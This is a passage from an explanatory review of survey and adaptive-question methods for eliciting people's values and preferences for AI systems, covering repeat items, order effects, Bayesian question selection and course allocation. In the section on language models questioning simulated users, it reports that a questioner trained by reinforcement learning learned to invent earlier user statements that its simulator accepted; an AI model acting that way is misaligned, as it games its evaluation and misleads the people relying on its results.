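Ghafouri and colleagues' practical advice is more cautious than their main filter. They recommend giving each person at least 15 to 20 repeat items, with at least 20 other items in between, and reviewing flagged cases before excluding anyone. Even then, a person whose true rate of agreement is 80% could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify people who answer at random, but not to rank the rest. They also suggest offering an "unsure" option, which lets undecided people stay in the data.

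### When disagreement shows a lasting difference

Anonymous single choices can't separate lasting differences from noise. Saravanan and colleagues show what repeated choices and an "unsure" option each add. Forced choices can hide people who have no preference. If 40% of people prefer policy A to policy B, and the other 60% have no preference but must choose and so toss a coin, A gets 70% of the choices and B gets 30%, although nobody prefers B.

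Two answers from the same person reveal how much of the disagreement lasts. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the chance that two different people give different answers, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the chance that one person's two answers differ. Lasting disagreement is then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}})$$

When answers to a question split evenly, this measure ranges from 0, when two people's answers differ no more often than one person's repeated answers, to 1, when half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.

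In one divisive kidney choice from Study Two, one patient received 52.9% of the choices. Two random answers would differ 49.8% of the time if they came from different people, and about 20% if they came from the same person, so the formula gives a $\tau$ of about 0.6. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between people, at least over two weeks, even though only a few participants were perfectly stable.

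Repeating a question doesn't show how many people are undecided. Someone who can't decide and tosses a coin each time gives the same pattern of answers as someone who values both options equally and chooses noisily. An "unsure" option measures the share of undecided people directly, if they use it when it applies. A study that aims to measure both lasting disagreement and the share of undecided people therefore needs repeated questions and an "unsure" option.

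If many people are undecided, the developer should ask more questions or have the AI system hold back. If few are undecided but lasting disagreement is high, the system could adapt to different users. If indecision and lasting disagreement are both low, averaging the answers is reasonable. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose between these responses only with both repeated questions and an "unsure" option. The simulated people followed the theory's own assumptions, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

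Like other methods that rely on repeats, this one can fail if people copy their earlier answers from memory. If everyone chose their first answer by coin toss and then copied it, $D_{\text{within}}$ would be 0 and $\tau$ would be 1, so a population with no views would look deeply divided. A high $\tau$ also doesn't prove that people hold different values, because there may be lasting differences in how they interpret the question.

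### Whether consistency is an artefact

When people see cases together, their answers often become more alike. Comparison may have distorted their views or helped them form better ones.

The case for trusting comparison is that it gives people information. Someone who has seen both dictionaries knows more about each than someone who has seen only one. Comparison can also expose the influence of wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. After a similar problem with the opposite wording, the share choosing the gamble moved towards 50% under both wordings. Few people would defend a choice that depends on whether a survey says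 "200 of 800 will be saved" or "600 of 800 will die", so the shift looks like an improvement.

The trolley results are the best evidence against the view that comparison simply helps people reach a considered view. People had the same information once they had read both cases, so if that view were right, the order shouldn't have affected how many treated the cases alike. But 24% treated them alike in one order and 45% in the other, so at least 21% of people would have given a different pattern of answers if they had seen the cases in the opposite order.

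The value of greater consistency depends largely on whether the difference between the cases should matter. Almost everyone agrees that it shouldn't when the cases are two wordings of the same outcome, so consistency there is a gain. The purpose of the trolley survey, however, is to find out whether pushing is worse than diverting. A person who ends up rating them alike may have recognized that the distinction is irrelevant, or may have lost sight of a distinction they would defend on reflection.

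Whether to collect comparisons or single ratings also depends on how the data will be used. People who help write a policy for allocating donor kidneys should probably see patients side by side, because the policy must choose between them. For a chatbot reply that a user will read without seeing alternatives, ratings of single replies are at least as relevant as comparisons.

A survey could also show people their answers to both cases together and let them revise either one. In the follow-up study, participants had time to reflect before each answer but did not review the two answers together afterward. If people who saw the cases in different orders ended up with the same pattern of answers after such a review, that pattern would be much more likely to reflect their considered view. If the gap between the orders remained, the designer should report results for each order instead of choosing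 one. Longer forms of reflection need a planned sequence of steps, and whoever plans it can also steer the answers.

### A diagnostic table

| Pattern in the data | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| People answer a case differently when it comes second | Carry-over from the earlier case | Use first answers for the marginal distribution, and report linked answers separately for each order |
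| Answers to two cases agree more in one sitting than a week apart | A pull towards consistency, or drift over the week | Check repeat items over the same interval; if they are stable, suspect carry-over |
| An option wins side by side but gets the lower rating alone | One feature is hard to judge without a comparison | Use the format in which people will meet the option |
| Repeat items agree within a sitting but not between sittings | Mood, surroundings or memory of recent answers | Ask about mood, and vary the time between repeats |
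| Repeat items change only when the choice is close | A weak preference, or none either way | Offer an "unsure" option, and keep the person in the data |
| Repeat items change even when the choice is easy | Inattention, confusion or a non-attitude | Check attention and instructions, then review the person's answers before excluding them |
| A person relies on fewer features over time | A more settled view, or fatigue | Ask for reasons, and try shorter sessions |
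| Equivalent wordings get different answers | A constructed preference, or a real difference in meaning | Ask other people whether the wordings mean the same, then revise them |
| People disagree with each other but not with themselves | Different values, different readings of the question, or copying from memory | Ask what they took the question to mean, and disguise the repeats better |
| Many people choose "unsure" | Missing information, balanced reasons or a wish to move on | Ask which applies, and provide the missing details |

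## Choosing each question from the earlier answers

A fixed survey gives everyone the same questions, even when a person's earlier answers make the next answer easy to predict. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, nearly all the philosophers who did not accept diverting the trolley also did not accept pushing the man off the footbridge. Asking about pushing the man therefore adds little once someone has rejected diverting the trolley. In active preference learning, a computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, so it can skip questions whose answers are predictable. This can save many questions if the assumptions it uses about people are roughly right. But the usual way of scoring possible questions can miss patterns across several answers, which are the main reason for linking answers.

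### The loop

The method repeats a short series of steps:

1. The designer lists some value models, which are hypotheses about how the person decides, and gives each a prior probability. Linked answers from earlier participants are a good basis for these probabilities.
2. The computer draws up a list of candidate questions.
3. It scores each candidate by how much the answer is likely to help.
4. It asks the question with the highest score.
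5. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the chance that this model gave to the person's answer, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
6. It returns to step 2, or stops if it has used up its budget or no remaining question scores highly enough.

The usual score is expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the quantity sought. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in units called bits. Entropy is 0 when one model is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the gain from question $x$ in two equivalent forms, where $\theta$ is the value model and $y$ is the answer:

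$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(\theta \mid y, x)] = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[p(y \mid \theta, x)]$$

The first form is the uncertainty about the person's values now, minus the average uncertainty about them after the answer. The second, which is often easier to calculate, is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the part that would remain even if we knew the person's values.

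Suppose a person follows one of four rules about the trolley cases, all equally likely at first, and 90% of the time gives the answer their rule implies.

| Rule | Switch | Loop | Footbridge | At first | After accepting the loop | After also rejecting the footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25% | 45% | 8.3% |
| No personal force | Yes | Yes | No | 25% | 45% | 75% |
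| No death as a means | Yes | No | No | 25% | 5% | 8.3% |
| No killing | No | No | No | 25% | 5% | 8.3% |

The loop question divides the rules evenly, so a yes has a probability of one half and the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If we knew the rule, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits because of the 10% error rate. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. The expected gain is only 0.41 bits for the switch and for the footbridge, so the computer asks about the loop.

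If the person says yes to the loop, the footbridge scores 0.53 bits and the switch only 0.12. Repeating the loop would score 0.21, assuming the person answered afresh. The computer therefore asks about the footbridge, and a "no" raises the probability of "no personal force" to 75%. If the person instead says no to the loop, the computer asks about the switch next, because that would separate the two most likely remaining rules.

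### Cutting down the hypotheses

An older approach, generalised binary search, chooses the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, explain that this is equivalent to maximising information gain when answers contain no noise and the aim is to find the exact hypothesis. In that setting, it needs on average at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best possible plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis.

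Eliminating models is risky when answers are noisy. In the trolley example, binary search would settle on one rule after two questions. But 19% of people would give at least one answer that didn't fit their rule, and the computer would then permanently eliminate the right rule. With Bayes' rule, an unlikely model remains possible, and later answers can make it likely again.

Choosing the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly can also waste a turn. In a guessing game about famous people, Choudhury and colleagues compare "Is this person European?" with "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" Both answers are uncertain. Knowing who the person is settles the first, so that question scores 0.80 bits in their example. The second would still be a guess, so that question scores only 0.01 bits. In a moral survey, a confusing dilemma may divide people evenly while revealing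 almost nothing about their values.

Robotics researchers use a related score called volume removal, which is highest for the question expected to rule out the largest share of the possible feature weights. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) cites earlier work in which choosing questions by information gain, rather than volume removal, sped up learning and made the questions easier to answer.

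The best way to score questions also depends on what the collector needs to know. Suppose the estimated utility difference for one pair lies between 1 and 5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.3. The first estimate is less precise, but it already shows which option the person prefers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a collector who only wants to predict choices should ask about the second pair. Classical criteria such as D-efficiency measure only precision, not how close an estimate is to zero. However, Zhao and Jun assume a single true set of weights, and people most often change their answers on close choices.

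### When each question looks useless alone

Suppose a collector wants to know whether a person treats two yes/no cases alike, and the four possible patterns of answers are equally likely:

| | Yes to case 2 | No to case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes to case 1** | 25%, alike | 25%, different |
| **No to case 1** | 25%, different | 25%, alike |

Before any questions, the chance that the person treats the two cases alike is 50%. If they say yes to case 1, only the top row remains, and the chance is still 50%. It is also 50% if they say no, and the same is true for case 2. Either answer alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about whether the person treats the cases alike, but both together give 1 bit, which is all the collector needs.

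*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses this structure, known in logic as XOR, as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination. A computer that scores one question at a time has no reason to ask either question. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) warns that such a method can stop too early because no single question seems worth asking, and here it would stop before asking anything.

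The same pattern holds when answers are noisy. If each answer matches the person's real view 90% of the time, the pair yields 0.32 bits, and each question alone still yields none.

It helps to give the patterns of answers unequal probabilities. Among the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, almost exactly half gave the same verdict on the switch and the footbridge. A computer that started from their joint distribution would expect to gain 0.26 bits of information from the switch case alone and 0.30 from the footbridge, because few people who reject diverting accept pushing. It would ask about the footbridge first, then the switch. A good prior based on linked answers can therefore get the questioning started. The danger is greatest when the designer has no such data and treats every pattern as equally likely.

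The failure occurs because we are trying to learn a relation between answers. If the aim were to learn the person's full pattern of answers, each question would score 1 bit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has diminishing returns if the answers are independent once we know the quantity sought. A question then never becomes more useful after we ask another. The answers to the two cases don't meet this condition, because once we know that the person treats the cases alike, either answer determines the other.

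### Scoring pairs and planning ahead

The most direct remedy is to score questions in pairs or larger batches instead of one at a time. Another is to look ahead, so that the first question's score includes the value of the best second question after each possible answer. Looking ahead is more flexible because the second question can depend on the first answer, as it did in the trolley example.

Golovin and colleagues offer a third remedy, equivalence class edge cutting (EC²). The computer draws a line between any two hypotheses that give different answers to what the collector wants to know, and weights the line by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a line when it rules out either of the hypotheses the line joins. The computer picks the question that is expected to cut the most weight. In the example above, four lines join the two "alike" patterns to the two "different" ones.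 A yes to case 1 cuts three of them, so the question scores well even though its answer alone gives no information about the relation.

An example with ten yes/no cases makes the drawbacks of each remedy clearer. Suppose all answer patterns are equally likely, answers have no noise, and the collector only wants to know whether the person treats cases 1 and 2 alike.

| What the computer scores | Average questions needed | Scores before the first question |
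|---|---|---|
| Information about the relation, one question at a time | Stops at once; 4.7 if it must continue and breaks ties at random | 10 |
| Information about the full pattern, one question at a time | 7.3 | 10 |
| EC², one question at a time | 4.7 | 10 |
| Information about the relation, in pairs | 2 | 45 |
| Information about the relation, looking two questions ahead | 2 | 180 |

EC² does better than seeking the full pattern, but at first it can't tell the two relevant cases from the other eight, because all ten cut the same weight. After one relevant question, it goes straight to the other. Its main advantage is that, even in harder problems, it needs on average at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan. Golovin and colleagues show that, in some problems with $n$ hypotheses, choosing each question for its own information about the relation can take about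 $n/\log n$ times as many questions as the best plan.

The guarantee assumes that each hypothesis determines every answer. To allow for noise, Golovin and colleagues make several copies of each hypothesis, each with different answers flipped, and group the copies together. If any combination of ten answers may be wrong, each hypothesis needs 1,024 copies, so they also provide a faster approximation. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) adds that when answers are noisy, even asking every question may not cut all the lines.

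The computation needed to score pairs grows quickly. The kidney survey described earlier had 3,240 possible choices between patients, which form about 5.2 million pairs and 5.7 billion triples. Looking ahead requires about 21 million scores for two steps and 136 billion for three. Finding the best complete plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

A designer who knows which cases belong together can avoid most of this computation by treating each contrast set as one item. The computer scores the set as a whole and, if it chooses the set, asks every question in it, perhaps with other questions in between. A survey with 50 contrast sets needs only 50 scores per round. This works only for relations the designer has thought of in advance.

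### Changes of mind, wrong models and noise

Even a good score depends on its assumptions. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when these assumptions fail by simulating people choosing between cases with 3 to 15 features. In the basic version, each simulated person added up the features using fixed weights.

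The researchers compared choosing questions at random with two active methods. One picked the pair of options closest to the boundary between predicting the first option and predicting the second. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair with the highest information gain. After 5 to 50 answers, a linear model predicted the simulated person's choices on 1,000 new pairs, and the researchers averaged each result over 50 simulated people.

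| Problem | Active questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| One change of mind, 5 features | The Bayesian method recovered well, moving ahead within 10 questions of an early switch to a single feature, and within 20 of a complete change |
| One change of mind after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both active methods often did the same or worse |
| The person follows if–then rules, but the computer assumes a weighted sum | The same or worse with few features; the Bayesian method was slightly better with many |
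| The weight of one feature depends on another | Better only when such interactions were much fewer than the features |
| The person uses features missing from the survey | The lead shrank as more features were missing |
| Noise affects each choice after the person has weighed the options | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise; the boundary method lost its lead |
| The weights themselves vary from one answer to the next | No better at almost any level of noise |

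If a person changes their mind, an active method keeps choosing questions that suit their old views. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, although the final estimate still includes the outdated answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but a designer would need to know what kind of change to expect.

The last two rows matter most for moral surveys because they show that the source of the noise can be more important than the amount. Bayesian questioning still helps when a person has stable weights but makes mistakes on close choices. If the weights themselves change, as some participants' estimated weights did between sessions in the kidney experiments, choosing questions carefully may have no benefit.

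These are only simulations, and Keswani and colleagues call for studies that give real participants both kinds of question. They also suggest using a fixed set of questions that was informative about earlier participants, which would be a tougher comparison than random questions.

### Language models questioning simulated users

The loop described above requires a list of hypotheses and a list of questions. A language model can write both during the conversation, so the designer doesn't have to specify every feature in advance. In Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, the model proposes hypotheses and discards those that conflict with earlier replies. It then writes several varied multiple-choice questions and estimates how the person would answer each one if a given hypothesis were true. A program calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

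They tested it on 20 Questions, a game in which the questioner must identify something by asking up to 20 yes/no questions. Another language model gave the answers. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 100 targets of each kind:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asks what it likes | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
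| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM without discarding conflicting hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows why it is important to keep track of earlier answers. Without the check, the model kept proposing hypotheses that those answers had already ruled out. Choosing questions by information gain then helped little, because it relied on a wrong measure of uncertainty.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried the method on 200 written profiles of film tastes. A language model played each user and answered five questions, and the questioner then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of the simpler methods, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. A taste in films is harder to define than an animal. The ratings came from the same model that played the user.

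In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train the model that asks the questions rather than calculating a score. They take a complete profile of a film viewer, remove one detail at a time, starting with the most specific, and write a question that would recover each detail. A model trained on these examples learns to ask about genres before directors. This order makes the conversation natural, but the method doesn't measure how much a question would reveal about the particular user. Simulated users again gave the answers.

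*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method for predicting the preferences of new users about whom the system has no information. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together, such as a wish for detailed explanations and a wish for worked examples. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts their other preferences. The researchers measured how well a chatbot's final reply suited the user, on a scale where 0% is a reply written without any information about the user's preferences and 100% is one written with the full profile. CAPE averaged 80.8% across four subjects, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions.

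However, a baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added about five percentage points. Most of that improvement came from the correlations learned from other users. Without them, the score stayed near the baseline no matter how many questions CAPE asked. Five adaptively chosen questions did only about as well as six random ones. A designer with a limited budget may gain more from collecting complete linked answers from an initial group than from improving how questions are chosen.

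Bose and colleagues also measured how often two users who gave different answers got different follow-up questions. A high rate does not show that the questions are good. On mathematics problems, one chatbot changed its next question more often than CAPE did (44% against 39%) but scored only 26% on how well its replies suited the user.

Simulated users can also give misleading results. When they elaborated on their answers, the questioner trained by reinforcement learning learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. The main results use simulated users who volunteer no extra information, so they give little evidence of how well the method would handle real people who ramble or change their minds.

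### Results from real people

Some studies replay answers that real people gave earlier. The computer picks a question, looks up the person's recorded answer and continues as if the person had just given it. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) did this in *VISTA*, using the World Values Survey in the United States and Britain. They trained their system on 3,956 people and tested its question selection on 848 others. The system summarises each person's values as 32 numbers with a margin of uncertainty, and uses them to adjust a language model's predictions of that person's answers.

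VISTA chooses the question that should reveal most about how the person would answer a set of target questions, rather than about all their values. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start. With a pool of 131 questions, asking one gave 43.5% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full record would bring, and asking two gave 70.1%. VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 questions, with 93.5% of the improvement.

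Standard adaptive testing, which places each person on a single scale, stopped after an average of 6.7 questions and scored 31.2%. With its best stopping rule, it scored 42.2%. A single scale is probably too simple for a survey that covers religion, economics, immigration and science.

These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. VISTA was only 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of adaptive testing. If both methods' percentages refer to the same full improvement, asking the entire questionnaire raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Results were weaker on the second data set, PrimeX, with 858 Americans and a pool of 33 questions. VISTA stopped after asking about a quarter of the questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement. Standard adaptive testing asked nearly all of its ten questions and achieved 58.3%. The difference between 62.5% and 58.3% was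 not statistically significant.

Researchers can also choose whom to ask. *Whom to Query for What* (2026) selects questions and respondents together to learn about a group, and fills in missing answers using people with similar records. It reports consistent gains on three sets of real opinion data when only a few answers can be collected. But predicted answers are poor evidence of how values go together, because they partly reproduce correlations already built into the model.

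A replay uses real answers, but they come from a different survey that asked questions in its own order, so it can't show whether people would have answered differently, or quit halfway, if the computer had chosen their questions.

Live tests are rarer. Golovin and colleagues used a fast version of EC² with human participants to test which of several economic theories best described people's choices about money. The method worked in real time and showed that different people fitted different theories. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2023 online project that chose questions based on earlier answers to learn how people would prioritise COVID-19 patients.

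*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested adaptive questions on 12 people. Participants chose between pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The computer updated its estimates after every answer and used them to choose the next pair. In some conditions, it started with a deliberately uncertain prior for the feature it had learned badly from earlier demonstrations, such as the distance from a person. In others, it told participants which feature to concentrate on. After ten questions, both changes had significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together.

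Merker and colleagues included random questions only in simulations. Every condition with people was adaptive, so the study doesn't show that adaptive questions beat random ones with people. They also told participants the robot's goals, so participants were conveying a set task rather than their own values.

The explanations made questions easier to answer, but telling people what to focus on also influences what they weigh. In the simulations, when only one feature needed attention, performance with the explanations improved at first and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. For moral choices, that balance is often what the collector wants to learn.

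### When to use a fixed survey

A fixed survey is better for estimating the joint distribution of answers to particular cases, because that requires everyone to answer all of them. It also makes sense when there are few enough questions to ask them all, as in the kidney survey, where each person judged all 28 pairs of patient profiles. Adaptive selection would remove few questions from such a small pool and would leave gaps in the data.

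Designers should also prefer a fixed survey when they lack a convincing value model, or when they expect people to change their minds partway through a survey with many features. Good priors usually require linked answers from earlier participants, so the first round of a new study should normally use fixed or random questions.

Order effects are harder to control in an adaptive survey than in a fixed one, where the designer can counterbalance the order of the cases. In an adaptive survey, a person's answers determine the order, so people with different values see different sequences. If the sequence then affects their later answers, an analyst can't easily separate that effect from the original difference in values. People may also learn which answers make an adaptive survey end sooner.

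Adaptive questions are most useful when there are many questions to choose from, each person has little time, and the main aim is to serve that person well. They suit an assistant learning how a new user likes explanations much better than a study of how moral views are distributed in a country.

### Keeping the data reusable

Adaptive data can mislead people who reuse them for a new purpose. In the trolley example, people who accept the loop see the footbridge case next, and people who reject it see the switch case. Suppose half of people accept the loop, and 55% of them would approve of pushing, compared with 5% of those who reject it. The true approval rate for pushing would be 30%, but the data would show 55%, because only people who accepted the loop saw the footbridge case.

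The solution is to give every question some chance of appearing, whatever the person has said before. Suppose the computer shows the footbridge to a random 10% of the people who reject the loop. Out of 1,000 people, 500 would see it because they accepted the loop, and about 50 others would see it by chance. The analyst then estimates the approval rate as

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

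where the sums cover everyone who saw the question, $y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ approved and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the computer would show them the question, given their earlier answers. Each of the 50 counts ten times, which brings the estimate back to 30% on average. The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 ordinary answers, because half the population is represented by 50 people.

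An analyst who uses Bayes' rule with the correct value models doesn't need these weights, since the data already contain the answers that determined each question. But future analysts may want to test the models. A computer that chooses questions using a model with no interactions between features may never ask the questions that would reveal one. Keswani and colleagues warn that actively collected data depend on the model used to choose the questions and may not suit another model.

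To estimate joint distributions, the designer should randomise whole contrast sets instead of single questions. If 1,000 people each answer ten questions drawn at random from a pool of 131, only about five people will answer both questions in any particular pair. A small core of cases that everyone answers is much more efficient for the comparisons that matter most.

In the kidney survey with 24 choices per person, a designer could keep the eight common pairs, draw four pairs at random and let the computer choose the other twelve. The random pairs would provide a fair test of the model's predictions, but the computer's choices wouldn't, because it tends to pick pairs that are hard to predict. Mixing the three kinds in random order would stop fatigue from affecting one kind more than the others.

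The designer could also assign a random tenth of participants to a version with no adaptive questions. Comparing how well the model predicts each group's answers to the random pairs would show whether the adaptive method was worth using. For each question, the designer should record its position, its chance of being shown, the list of candidates and the version of the model that chose it. Analysts need these chances to calculate the weights, and may be unable to reconstruct them once the model has changed.

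## Learning the value of things in combination

Most of the surveys described so far ask about one option at a time, such as a patient, a reply or a policy. People also have to choose sets of items, called bundles, such as the safeguards in a privacy law. The value of one item can depend on which others are in the bundle. Asking about every possible bundle quickly becomes impractical, so a collector has to make assumptions about how the items' values combine.

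### Complements and substitutes

Suppose Grace is choosing privacy protections for a messaging app. On their own, she values them as follows:

- A, encrypting messages in transit: 10
- B, encrypting the stored copies: 10
- C, a login code sent by text message: 40
- D, a login code from a separate app: 35

A does little for Grace if a thief can read the stored copies, and B does little if a thief can read messages on the way. Having both is worth 80 to her. Items that are worth more together than the sum of their separate values are called complements. The two login codes, C and D, are substitutes. They do much the same job, so together they are worth only 45.

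Under additive utility, a bundle is worth the sum of its items' separate values. If the app can offer only two protections, this assumption leads to a bad choice:

| Pair | Sum of separate values | True value to Grace |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 80 |
| A and C | 50 | 50 |
| A and D | 45 | 45 |
| B and C | 50 | 50 |
| B and D | 45 | 45 |
| C and D | 75 | 45 |

Ranking the pairs by the sum of their items' ratings puts C and D first, although that pair is tied for worst, and puts the best pair last. Rating single items more carefully would not help, because these ratings are already exact.

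A collector can test for additive utility by offering Grace two coin tosses. The first gives her both A and B or neither, and the second gives her either A or B. Both tosses give her a 50% chance of getting each protection, so they would be equally good if her utility were additive. For Grace, the first is worth 40 on average and the second only 10.

### Models between one extreme and the other

Ten items form 1,023 non-empty bundles, and in principle each could have a value unrelated to the rest. A common compromise gives each item a value $v_i$ and each pair an adjustment $a_{ij}$:

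$$u(S) = \sum_{i \in S} v_i + \sum_{i<j;\; i,j \in S} a_{ij}$$

For ten items, this model has 55 parameters, with 10 for the single items and 45 for the pairs. Grace's adjustments are +60 for the pair A and B, −30 for the pair C and D, and zero for the other pairs. The model can't represent three protections that are useless until all three are in place. Each protection is worth nothing alone or in a pair, so the model gives the full set a value of zero too.

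Generalized additive utility allows groups larger than pairs. The designer sorts the items into groups, which may overlap, and a bundle's value is the sum of what its items are worth within each group. Ten items split into groups of three, three and four need 7 + 7 + 15 = 29 parameters, fewer than the pairwise model, and those parameters cover every interaction inside a group. The model assumes that items that never share a group don't interact. If a login code makes encryption more valuable but the two never share a group, the model can't capture that effect, however much data is collected. The designer therefore has to know in advance which items interact, much as a survey designer has to choose which interactions between features to include.

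### Three kinds of question

A value query asks a person how much a bundle is worth. Three of these queries are enough to work out the interaction between two items. Grace values A and B together at 80 and each alone at 10, so the adjustment is 80 − 10 − 10 = +60. But people find it hard to put precise numbers on what they want, especially when no money is involved.

In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) prefer comparison queries, in which a person says which of two bundles is better, because they take less mental effort. One answer only ranks two bundles, but several linked answers can reveal an interaction between items, even though the person gives no numbers. For example, Grace prefers C to A and D to B, yet she prefers A and B together to C and D together. No additive utility fits all three answers, so unless Grace made a mistake,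 some of the items must interact.

This inference requires all three answers to come from the same person. Imagine three people who all have additive utilities:

| | C compared with A | D compared with B | A and B, or C and D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | C better by 1 | D better by 1 | C and D |
| Second person | C better by 1 | B better by 5 | A and B |
| Third person | A better by 5 | D better by 1 | A and B |

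Two out of three people prefer C to A, two out of three prefer D to B, and two out of three prefer A and B together to C and D together. The majority preferences match Grace's, although nobody in the group sees any interaction between the items.

A demand query gives prices and asks for the best bundle to buy. If each protection costs 30, Grace would buy A, B and C, which together are worth 120 to her and cost 90. Her answer shows that she finds this purchase at least as good as all 15 alternatives, including buying nothing. With ten items, one answer would compare her choice with 1,023 alternatives. But the person has to search through the alternatives to answer, which is difficult. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses an easier version that proposes a bundle at given prices and lets the person accept it or name a better one.

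Such questions come from combinatorial auctions, in which people bid for bundles. Huang and colleagues take the standard method as their baseline. In this method, a computer keeps a list of bundles and their values for each bidder, and assumes any other bundle is worth as much as the best listed bundle inside it. The computer works out an allocation with prices and asks each bidder whether they are satisfied. If a bidder names a better bundle, the computer asks for its value, then asks about removing items one at a time, and lists the smallest bundle that keeps the full value. It repeats this process until everyone is satisfied. Describing one bidder's values with 20 bundles of ten items each may take 20 demand queries and 200 value queries, which is too many for most people.

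### Course allocation from first report to final schedule

Universities allocate places on courses without money. Students may want two courses together because they complement each other, or only one of two that overlap. Some business schools use a system called Course Match, in which students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair.

The economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested this form in a laboratory experiment with 25 courses. Students gave values for only about half of the courses. Out of 300 possible adjustments, the average student entered 1.08 and the median student entered none. When students later compared schedules directly, their choices contradicted their reports about 16% of the time.

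Soumalias and colleagues designed an extension that corrects such mistakes with comparison questions. It has five stages:

1. Students fill in the usual form.
2. The system trains a separate neural network on each student's form to predict the value of any schedule. The network can represent interactions among three or more courses.
3. The system gives students nearly equal budgets of pretend money and looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats.
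4. Students who wish to can answer comparison questions. The system finds the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that it hasn't asked about yet, and places it in a ranked list of earlier schedules. It starts near the middle of the list, so each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions. Once the schedule has a place, the system retrains the network.
5. The system recalculates prices using the networks' predictions and assigns each student the best schedule they can afford. It raises the price of any course that is too full, then lets students buy leftover seats.

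Putting ten schedules in a ranked list takes at most 25 answers, which settle all 45 pairwise comparisons between them.

A small example shows how the questions correct mistakes. A student's true values for four courses are 85, 70, 50 and 40, but the student reports 75, 77, 42 and 45. The student can take any two courses except the first two together. Courses 2 and 4 have the highest reported total, but their true value is 110. The system asks the student to compare them with courses 1 and 4. The student prefers courses 1 and 4, so the system raises its estimate for course 1. A second question, about courses 1 and 3, corrects the order of courses 3 and 4. After two answers, the system has found the best schedule the student can take, courses 1 and 3, worth 135.

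The researchers tested the system on simulated students, whose preferences and reporting mistakes they matched to the laboratory results. Each simulation had 100 students who wanted up to five of 25 courses. In the table, 100 is the average utility when the allocation uses everyone's full, true preferences.

| Information used | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Form with typical mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
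| Form plus 1 comparison | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| Form plus 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Form plus 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Form plus 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Twenty well-chosen answers closed about half the gap between the ordinary form and full information, while ten random ones closed almost none of it. But a form filled in without mistakes would have scored 98.8, even though it allows only pairwise adjustments. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting errors, and very little from learning complicated interactions. The gains were nearly as large when the simulated students had purely additive preferences. A designer whose participants misreport simple values may get more from a few direct comparisons than from a more flexible model.

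These results assume that students make no mistakes in the comparisons. According to a later paper co-written by two of the same researchers, the system loses half its benefit if students get 16% of the comparisons wrong.

### Letting a language model answer the questions

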